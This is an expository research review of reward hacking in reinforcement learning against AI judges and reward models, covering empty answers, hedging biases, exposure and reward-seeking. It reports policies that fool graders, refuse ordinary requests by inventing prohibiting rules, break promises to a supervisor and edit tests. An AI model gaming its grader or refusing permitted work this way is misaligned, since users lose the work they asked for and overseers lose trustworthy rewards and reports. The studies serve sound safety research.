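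Kundu and colleagues suspected that this gap was the main cause. They trained a second policy with the same prompts and starting point, using a reward model that had also learned from 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness, and that policy didn't become evasive. The second reward model also differed in learning from hard labels throughout. But if hard labels make policies more extreme, as the 2022 results suggest, they would have made the second policy more likely to become evasive, so the missing data remains the likelier explanation.

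Whether the first policy was overoptimized depends on the reference judgment. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful as training went on. At 250 steps they rated it as harmless as a policy trained with the usual list of principles, but its rating later fell, because they had instructions to mark down evasive replies. A model trained to predict human ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 gave a different result. According to that model, the policy grew more harmless throughout training and ended up as the most harmless of the three policies in the experiment. (Against some stronger judges, policies have gone further and won high scores with invented refusals.)

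### More hedging or less?

Critics that look for harmlessness can push a policy toward caution, while those that look for correct or useful answers often push it toward overconfidence.

Fein and colleagues describe how a capable critic should rank answers. A correct and direct answer comes first, then a correct answer with a hedge, then a wrong answer with a hedge, and last a wrong answer given as certain. Under this ranking, hedging pays only when the policy is unsure. Suppose a hedge costs c points on a correct answer and gains g points on a wrong one. A policy that is right with probability p then gains from hedging when

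$$p < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If the critic adds as many points for hedging a wrong answer as it takes off for hedging a right one, the policy should hedge whenever its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the critic takes points off for hedging whether the answer is right or wrong, training will remove hedges even from pure guesses.

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested behaved like this second critic. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at telling right from wrong fell by an average of 22.6%. Most of the judges tested in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, though the effect was smaller in larger models.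 This bias may therefore be weaker in today's judges.

A hedge at the front of a short factual answer is a crude test, because useful hedges are often inside the argument. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests some of these embedded hedges with a benchmark that includes questions on law and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and model answers. For a category called hedge stripping, an AI model removed words such as "likely" and "generally" so that the conclusions looked certain. The two versions are almost the same length, and a good reward model should prefer the original.

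Two of the eight reward models failed badly, preferring the original in only 15 and 28 of 70 pairs. The other six did better than chance, at 57% to 77%, and the average over all eight was 60%. Because the hedges in the original answers were appropriate, this category tests whether a reward model prefers justified caveats, not whether it favors caution in general.

The same benchmark tests for the opposite fault, excessive caution, in a category where legal disclaimers replace the answer. The reward models preferred the original answer in 87% of pairs on average, and seven of the eight did so more often than on hedge stripping. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they didn't test whether policies trained against the weakest of these models would drop their caveats.

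Kimi K2's rubrics show how developers can themselves reward overconfidence. Besides forbidding praise, the rubrics penalize disclaimers and phrases like "I might be wrong", and they favor a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges that the model may therefore overstate its certainty, especially on questions that call for several perspectives. Rules meant to remove empty disclaimers can also remove useful information about how much to trust an answer.

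More recent instructions to judges are meant to prevent both faults. *MetaRubric* (2026), which studies how to revise rubrics during training, tells its reference judges not to reward "generic reassurance or unsupported certainty". This instruction shows which mistakes the developers expected judges to make, but not whether the judges follow it.

### Goblins

A policy can also pick up a word that the reward happens to favor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked for the cause.

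Nerdy, a personality that users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere. ChatGPT was instructed to use playful language to undercut pretension when using this personality, which explains some of the difference.

The rest seems to come from training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and an audit compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. It may have favored the words because they suggest playfulness, but the answers containing them may also have been more playful in other ways, so the audit doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the scores. OpenAI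 doesn't say whether a language model computed this reward, so the case shows how a reward for style can go wrong, but not necessarily how an AI critic can.

The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers written with them. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Reusing the model's own answers as training examples probably made this worse. Some rewarded answers that mentioned goblins went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them to use the word more freely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

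A single mention of a goblin does little harm, and OpenAI reports no measurement of whether the answers became less useful. To remove the habit, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it used the words more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent.

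## Which of a critic's flaws does a policy find first?

Training teaches a policy to exploit a critic's flaw only when the policy writes an answer that triggers the flaw and the critic rewards that answer. In simple cases, researchers can therefore predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by measuring the policy and the critic separately before training.

### Empty answers that judges accept

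A critic's flaws are easiest to count when the answers that trigger them have no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this kind of flaw when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the opening words of a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct, even though it only had to compare them with the right answer in its prompt.

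The researchers then gave several judges ten empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and short phrases that announce a solution. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Training can largely fix this flaw. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on data that included 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong answers. Both then accepted the empty answers at most 0.1% of the time on average on the same questions, though the larger judge still accepted several of them 3% to 5% of the time on a second set of questions.

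Some newer judges have few flaws of this kind, though a single flaw can be large. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts a lone symbol as the answer to most problems but rejects nearly all the other empty answers they tried. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5% of problems.

Knowing which bad answers a judge accepts isn't enough to predict which ones a policy will find. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies on math problems against each of two small judges, an original model and a version of it fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers. But after about 450 training steps, the policy trained against it began to submit single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. Its reward jumped, while its score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell steeply. The policy trained against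 the original judge never did this, although that judge accepted symbol-only answers on 24% of test problems, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues explain such differences with a quantity they call exposure. It is the number of rewarded answers of a given pattern that the starting policy would produce, on average, in one training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

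A pattern yields about N × p × FPR rewards per step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Suppose N is 256. If 2% of answers follow one pattern and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the pattern yields about 3.1 rewards per step. If 1% follow a second pattern and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that one yields about 2.3. The second is the worse flaw in the judge, but the first yields more rewards per step, so the policy should exploit it first.

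To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that sometimes wrote empty answers. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never did. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the study's 14 patterns. So the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with empty ones, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages among the patterns, which changed how often the policy wrote a pattern but not the judge's false-positive rate for it.

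They then ran GRPO 36 times, using seven judges in all. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and each time the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate on a pattern multiplied by the policy's rate of writing it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six of the 12 runs and the highest writing rate in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

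Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' result. Their 24% and 30% are averages over many symbol-only answers, whereas training reinforces particular strings. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted one such string on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. In their runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge all three times and the original judge once.

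Exposure also predicts roughly when exploitation will start. The patterns that took hold did so after accumulating between 234 and 804 rewarded answers, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. In the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted, exploitation starts at about step 88 for an exposure of 3.1 and about step 119 for 2.3. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of training.

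Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. The researchers repeated the test with only two patterns, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that the policy wrote one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the pattern the policy wrote more often won out over the one the judge accepted more often.

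All of this evidence comes from one small policy and patterns the researchers knew in advance. There was no exploitation in the three runs without planted answers, so the study can't show how often such patterns arise naturally. But in the runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, policies learned to write empty answers that nobody had planted.

### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

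All 12 runs with exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, the policy didn't learn to exploit any pattern, even when exposure reached 9.4. Exposure counts rewarded answers, but GRPO doesn't weight them all equally.

An accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the others in its group. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts can therefore get a larger advantage on a hard problem, where it may be the only one accepted, than on an easy problem, where several correct answers usually earn the same reward.

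Rejections matter as well, because each one makes the pattern less probable. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, a pattern's advantage is roughly

$$\frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where q is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones, which gives these averages:

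| How often the judge accepts the pattern | Average advantage, hard problems | Average advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| 90% | +1.8 | +0.5 |

On easy problems, the pattern with a 61% acceptance rate does slightly worse than the policy's ordinary answers, so training discourages it. The pattern with a 90% rate still becomes more common, but much more slowly than on hard problems.

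The same formula explains a prediction that failed. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern and predicted from exposure which other pattern would win. They were right three times. In the fourth run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

A policy can also switch from the first flaw to another. Once the first pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Exposure measured before training can't predict these switches, because it describes only the starting policy.

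The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the contrast. Even if difficulty is the whole cause, avoiding hard problems as a defense would remove the ones from which the policy has the most to learn.

### Biases that accompany good work

An empty answer to a math problem is plainly wrong, but many features that critics overrate also appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues studied such features with CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to a judge. One copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric. A second copy checks the answer for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if it finds that feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the sum, and the researchers track the rubric score alone as the reference judgment.

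They tested four biases: toward particular words, toward polite or reassuring closing phrases, toward praise for the answer itself and toward a fixed three-part format. They tried each bias on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. To date the onset of reward hacking, they looked for the first step at which two things were true: the bonus had clearly raised the average score, and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. (They also used these dates to test an automated detector.) Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

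| Bias | Task | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrases | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. A ratio of 0.53 means that if 10% of poor answers contained self-praise, only about 5.6% of good ones did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads early because training reinforces it along with those answers. When a feature appears mostly in poor answers, their lower rubric scores offset part of the bonus it earns.

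The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from only six runs, and even the features with the earliest onsets were about equally common in good and poor answers. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the link held. Yet at both bonuses, the three-part format had a later onset than the favored words in health answers, by more than 180 steps, although its odds ratio was higher. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset for those words from step 133 to step 70.

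No hacking appeared when the judge favored closing phrases in the instruction task or the three-part format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time, but they didn't extend the runs to see whether hacking would begin later. Their explanation would fit the idea of exposure, since a bonus has no effect until the policy writes something that earns it. How common each feature was at the start could also explain some of the differences in onset in the table.

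A policy can find a flaw easily and still have trouble exploiting it. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B managed the three-part format 66% of the time and each of the other three features at least 95% of the time. The format also spread slowly in training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

Self-praise emerged late but hurt performance on the health task the most. Training with that bias lowered the policy's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without an added bias raised it to 47.4.

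### Stumbling on a flaw or reasoning about the grader

In the examples so far, the policy found a flaw by chance, and training reinforced what worked. A policy that reasons about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, might instead infer what earns reward and deliberately produce it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

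In a simple example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Written reasoning is an unreliable measure because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, so Højmark and colleagues changed the belief itself. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. The first copy should be more honest if the model cares only about what the leadership wants, and the second should be more honest if it follows the grader.

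The documents describe two conflicting preferences because, in early tests that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume the other parties shared it. A change in behavior therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to satisfy.

The researchers applied this method to checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. These came from a run that improved the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, without any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise:

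| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their choices changed little in conflicts between users, the leadership and a fictional European law.

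Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. A policy can learn to submit an empty answer without any idea of why it works, and a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behavior. Still, each may make the other more likely. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

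People disagree about how much everyday misbehavior comes from reward-seeking. The LessWrong essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) distinguishes reflexes left over from training from a flexible pursuit of reward. Its author attributes many common faults of coding assistants to reflexes, because they persist even when the user makes clear that they are unwelcome. In the comments, a researcher who worked on the o3 measurements cited them as evidence that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The author already accepted this, so the two mainly disagree about how often it happens in ordinary use.

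The o3 measurements show that beliefs about the grader influenced what these checkpoints did, and that the influence grew during this run. The measurements come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the grader in the invented documents was an automated code grader, quite unlike a judge of essays or advice. They also don't show that the checkpoints were exploiting their graders in training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that o3 reasoned more and more about reward and oversight during its capabilities training, while the observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low.

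It is therefore unclear whether reward-seeking helps a policy find an AI critic's flaws sooner. If it does, measuring exposure before training could give false reassurance. Samples from the starting policy might contain few empty answers, but the policy could begin writing them on purpose if it later infers that the judge accepts them.

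## Does a stronger critic prevent overoptimization?

A stronger critic often delays overoptimization and lets the policy improve more first, but the policy can still overoptimize against it. "Stronger" can mean that the critic has more parameters, reasons before scoring, or agrees more closely with a trusted judge on a fixed set of answers. A critic can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another, and agreement on fixed answers poorly predicts what happens in training.

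### Larger judges and reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. Their reference judge, the OpenAI reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. They trained much smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce these scores, so all the training judges learned the same standard. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

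The decline described earlier in policies whose judges scored without reasoning occurred at every judge size, though larger judges generally delayed it and gave a higher peak. Liu and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the decline with the largest of these judges, which had 14 billion parameters. They added a KL penalty with weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but the policy ended up exploiting the judge at every weight. They also had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt, which the judge used both when learning to score and when scoring the policy, but the policies trained with rubrics also declined.

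The reasoning judges had 4 or 8 billion parameters and were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's. The scores that the reference judge gave to policies trained against these judges didn't decline, but rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge did decline, though less severely and from a higher peak than those trained against a 1.7B judge without reasoning.

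The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The 8B judge normally wrote about 980 tokens before scoring. Liu and colleagues trained two more versions on shorter reasoning; one wrote about 200 tokens and the other about 43. Policies exploited the 43-token judge most severely. The 200-token judge produced better policies, but on average they didn't match those trained against the full version.

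### A refusal that judges reward

Reward hacking caused the steep rise in the reference judge's scores. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from an 8B Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and praised its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy replied that it wasn't allowed to write essays. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented rule as real and judged the refusal correct, and it gave the reply a 9.

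Training against the stronger judge led the policy to an exploit that also worked on gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge meant to detect such exploits. The reference judge's score never fell, so by that measure no overoptimization happened, but a human reader who wanted the essay would disagree.

The researchers' original prompt told the judge to check for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. They then changed the prompt's format, content and structure and added rules against this particular strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

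The strategy also worked on a public benchmark. Arena-Hard-V2 uses another language model, here GPT-4.1, to compare a policy's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the harder technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. The other two policies, which started from Qwen models, scored lower, so the exploit's success depended partly on the policy.

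Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It added requirements to the user's request and met them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark the other answer down for missing them.

### Why agreement on fixed answers is a poor guide

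Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 answers written by other models. On the scale below, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The last column describes the scores that gpt-oss-120b gave to the policies late in training:

| Judge | Agreement | Late scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falling |
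| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | High, through the exploit |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Falling |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | High, through the exploit |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Falling |

Three of these judges have agreement scores within 0.1 points of each other, at about 86, but training ended differently with each. Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement got worse, while those trained against the 4B reasoning judge, which scored nearly four points lower, kept improving. One reason may be that the 738 answers were ordinary attempts at a task. They could show how well a judge ranks such attempts, but not how it scores an invented refusal, which a policy discovers only after hundreds of steps.

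The judge in the fifth row learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues conclude from its failure that judges benefit from supervision of their reasoning as well as their scores. A less encouraging explanation is that a judge imitating the reference judge's reasoning may also learn its mistakes. The policy's final score would then be high because its answers fool both judges. This can't fully explain the high score, since GPT-4.1 also rewarded the exploit and nobody had trained the judges to imitate GPT-4.1.

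An experiment on story writing produced almost the opposite result. Raychev and colleagues trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the preferences of a 32B reference judge. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference judge on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy according to the reference judge. On average, these policies peaked 126 Elo points higher, which means the reference judge would prefer their stories about 67% of the time. After the peak, they lost an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for the other policies.

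More training could make a judge worse at supplying rewards. A 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of story pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300 steps, but training a policy with the 250-step version gave better results.

The two studies may be more compatible than they seem. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Resemblance to the reference judge may also explain part of both results, since the judges that did best in each study were the ones built most like it. Liu's reference judge reasoned at length, and the best judges imitated its reasoning, while Raychev's reference judge and best judges all answered immediately. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own result. When they had a different and much larger Qwen model compare stories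 from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained against an immediate judge in only 42 of 80 cases.

The benefit of size is more consistent. With a 4B policy and judges that answered immediately, going from a 4B to a 14B judge raised the policy's rating by about 160 points, averaged over the five best checkpoints of each run. So extra size helped even when the judge was already as large as the policy. Among reasoning judges, though, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one. One highly rated policy also still relied on stock phrases, beginning 94% of its stories with the same line.

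### Better judges of school mathematics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The known answers served as the reference. Eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards in 12 policy-judge pairings. Each judge read a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and immediately decided whether the solution was right.

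Wang measured a judge's skill before training as the chance that it gives a higher score to a correct answer than to a wrong one, when each is drawn at random from the policy's own answers. This measure is called the AUC. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. To measure how badly a policy fooled the judge, Wang set a pass mark that 80% of correct answers reached before training, and tracked the false-positive rate (FPR) at that mark:

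$$\text{fooled share} = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR at the start}}{1 - \text{FPR at the start}}$$

Among the wrong answers that the judge would have rejected at the start, this is roughly the share it now accepts. With the Qwen2.5 7B judge and the smaller policy, for example, the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 47%, which gives a fooled share of 37%.

Here are the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The fooled share is the average over steps 101 to 150, and the accuracy is from step 150:

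| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled share | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 9% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 83% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% | 33% |

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled share. Over all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge also had the lower fooled share. But among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the fooled share ranged from 37% to 85%, so a developer can't choose a judge by size alone.

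Even the best judge only kept the policy from getting worse. Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points at any check in any of the 12 pairings. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang ran the same training with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress came from the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have learned much from any reward in such a short run.

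The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Among 220 such answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong plan in 127, a miscalculation in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Such answers are much harder to filter out than single symbols or empty phrases.

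Some wrong answers that fool one judge also fool others. Wang tested Llama 3.2 3B on wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers from runs against the weakest Qwen judge had little effect on it, but those from runs against the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it. The figures for the 7B judge include some correct answers misread as wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 policy trained on its own judgments also produced errors that judges from other model families accepted. If the mistakes that get past a better judge are also more likely to get past other judges, a second judge gives less protection when the first is better.

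Wang's result may not extend to judges with special training, since in the experiments by Huang and colleagues the policy exploited the more accurate, fine-tuned judge.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy?

Researchers disagree about what determines how soon and how severely a policy exploits its judge. Some think it depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Others think the judge's own skill matters most, whichever policy it scores. This matters to developers because policies keep improving. If the judge's lead over the policy matters most, a judge that is safe to train against today will become unsafe with the next generation of policies, but if its own skill matters most, a good enough judge can stay in use for longer.

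Most evidence fits both views. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge led to faster reward hacking, but a weaker judge has both less skill and less of a lead. To separate the two, researchers need pairings in which the judge with the larger lead is the less skilled one. Wang defined the judge's lead as

$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the policy's accuracy before training, and chose two such comparisons in advance:

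| Judge | Policy | Judge's lead | Steps until half fooled | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| | | | | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

If the judge's lead over the policy were the deciding factor, overoptimization should have started no earlier in the first pairing of each comparison than in the one below it. In both comparisons it started earlier in the first pairing and was more severe, which suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead.

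Another test keeps the judge fixed and changes the policy. A more capable policy reduces the judge's lead, so it should fool the judge sooner. In Wang's experiments, four judges scored both a smaller and a larger policy. With three of them, the larger policy took longer to reach a fooled share of 30%. With the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B, it was slightly faster, taking 45 steps compared with 49. The larger policy looks about twice as fast to reach 50% against that judge, but only one of the smaller policy's four runs got that far, so the comparison relies heavily on estimates for the other three.

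A more capable policy may be slower to overoptimize because it writes fewer wrong answers at the start, which leaves fewer for the judge to reward by mistake. Greater ability could also help a policy fool the judge, and the balance between these two effects may change as policies improve.

Experiments that varied the size of the policy also gave mixed results. Gao and colleagues trained 1.2B and 6B policies against the same reward model, and quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They had expected the larger policy to be overoptimized much faster, and they mention that some of their unpublished results disagreed with this one. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when trained against a 4B reasoning judge. An 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4B policy at about step 320, while two smaller ones were still near their best when the recorded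 run ended at about step 460. But when a 4B judge answered immediately, the 8B policy didn't peak until step 450.

Wang's 12 pairings can't settle the dispute, mainly because they include only two policies. By the formula above, the lead is a function of the AUC minus a constant for each policy. Skill and lead therefore rank the judges in the same order within each policy, and only comparisons between the two policies can separate the effect of skill from that of the lead. The fooled share has a rank correlation of −0.69 with skill and −0.30 with the lead, but the 95% interval for the difference extends to zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent even though many share a judge or a policy.

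A judge's AUC also depends partly on the ability of the policy it scores, so it isn't a pure measure of the judge's skill. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, perhaps because the better policy's mistakes are harder to spot.

Wang's pairings also barely test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, where the policy is clearly more capable than its judge. Only one of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many of the problems (58.5% compared with 61%). The policy fooled this judge almost completely, but it did the same to a Qwen2.5 judge of its own size, so any effect of using a smaller judge would have been hard to detect. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 67% of their problems. Their policy started slightly below that level and soon passed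 it, so its reward hacking happened largely while it was more capable than its judge, which Wang couldn't test.

### Tests with frontier critics

Most of these judges are small. The largest training judge had 14 billion parameters in Liu's and Raychev's studies and 8 billion in Wang's. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. One reason is the computing power that judges need during training. Each full run in Liu and colleagues' study took about 120 hours, with 32 GPUs for a reasoning judge and another 32 to train the policy.

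No published experiment seems to have trained a policy for long enough to test a leading model of late 2026 as the critic. The nearest case happened by accident, with an older commercial model, GPT-4o. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, 12 of which used GPT-4o for at least part of the reward. For factual questions, GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer, so it only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched.

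In one run, a 4B Qwen policy trained only on such questions suddenly scored far higher after about 400 steps. On a separate set of 150 questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its final answers as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and sections of supposed context. Repeating the judgments five times gave nearly the same result, so the gap came from bias, not noise. GPT-4o was also biased toward this style in answers from other policies. When Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to those answers without changing their content, the share it marked as correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points.

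The other runs showed no such jump, and Su saw no more reward hacking after replacing the long grading prompt with a five-line one. The shorter prompt may have fixed the problem, but only one of 16 runs had failed, so later runs might also have gone well without the change. Still, the case shows that a policy can exploit a much larger critic even when the critic has the correct answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stronger critics grading with rubrics substantially reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

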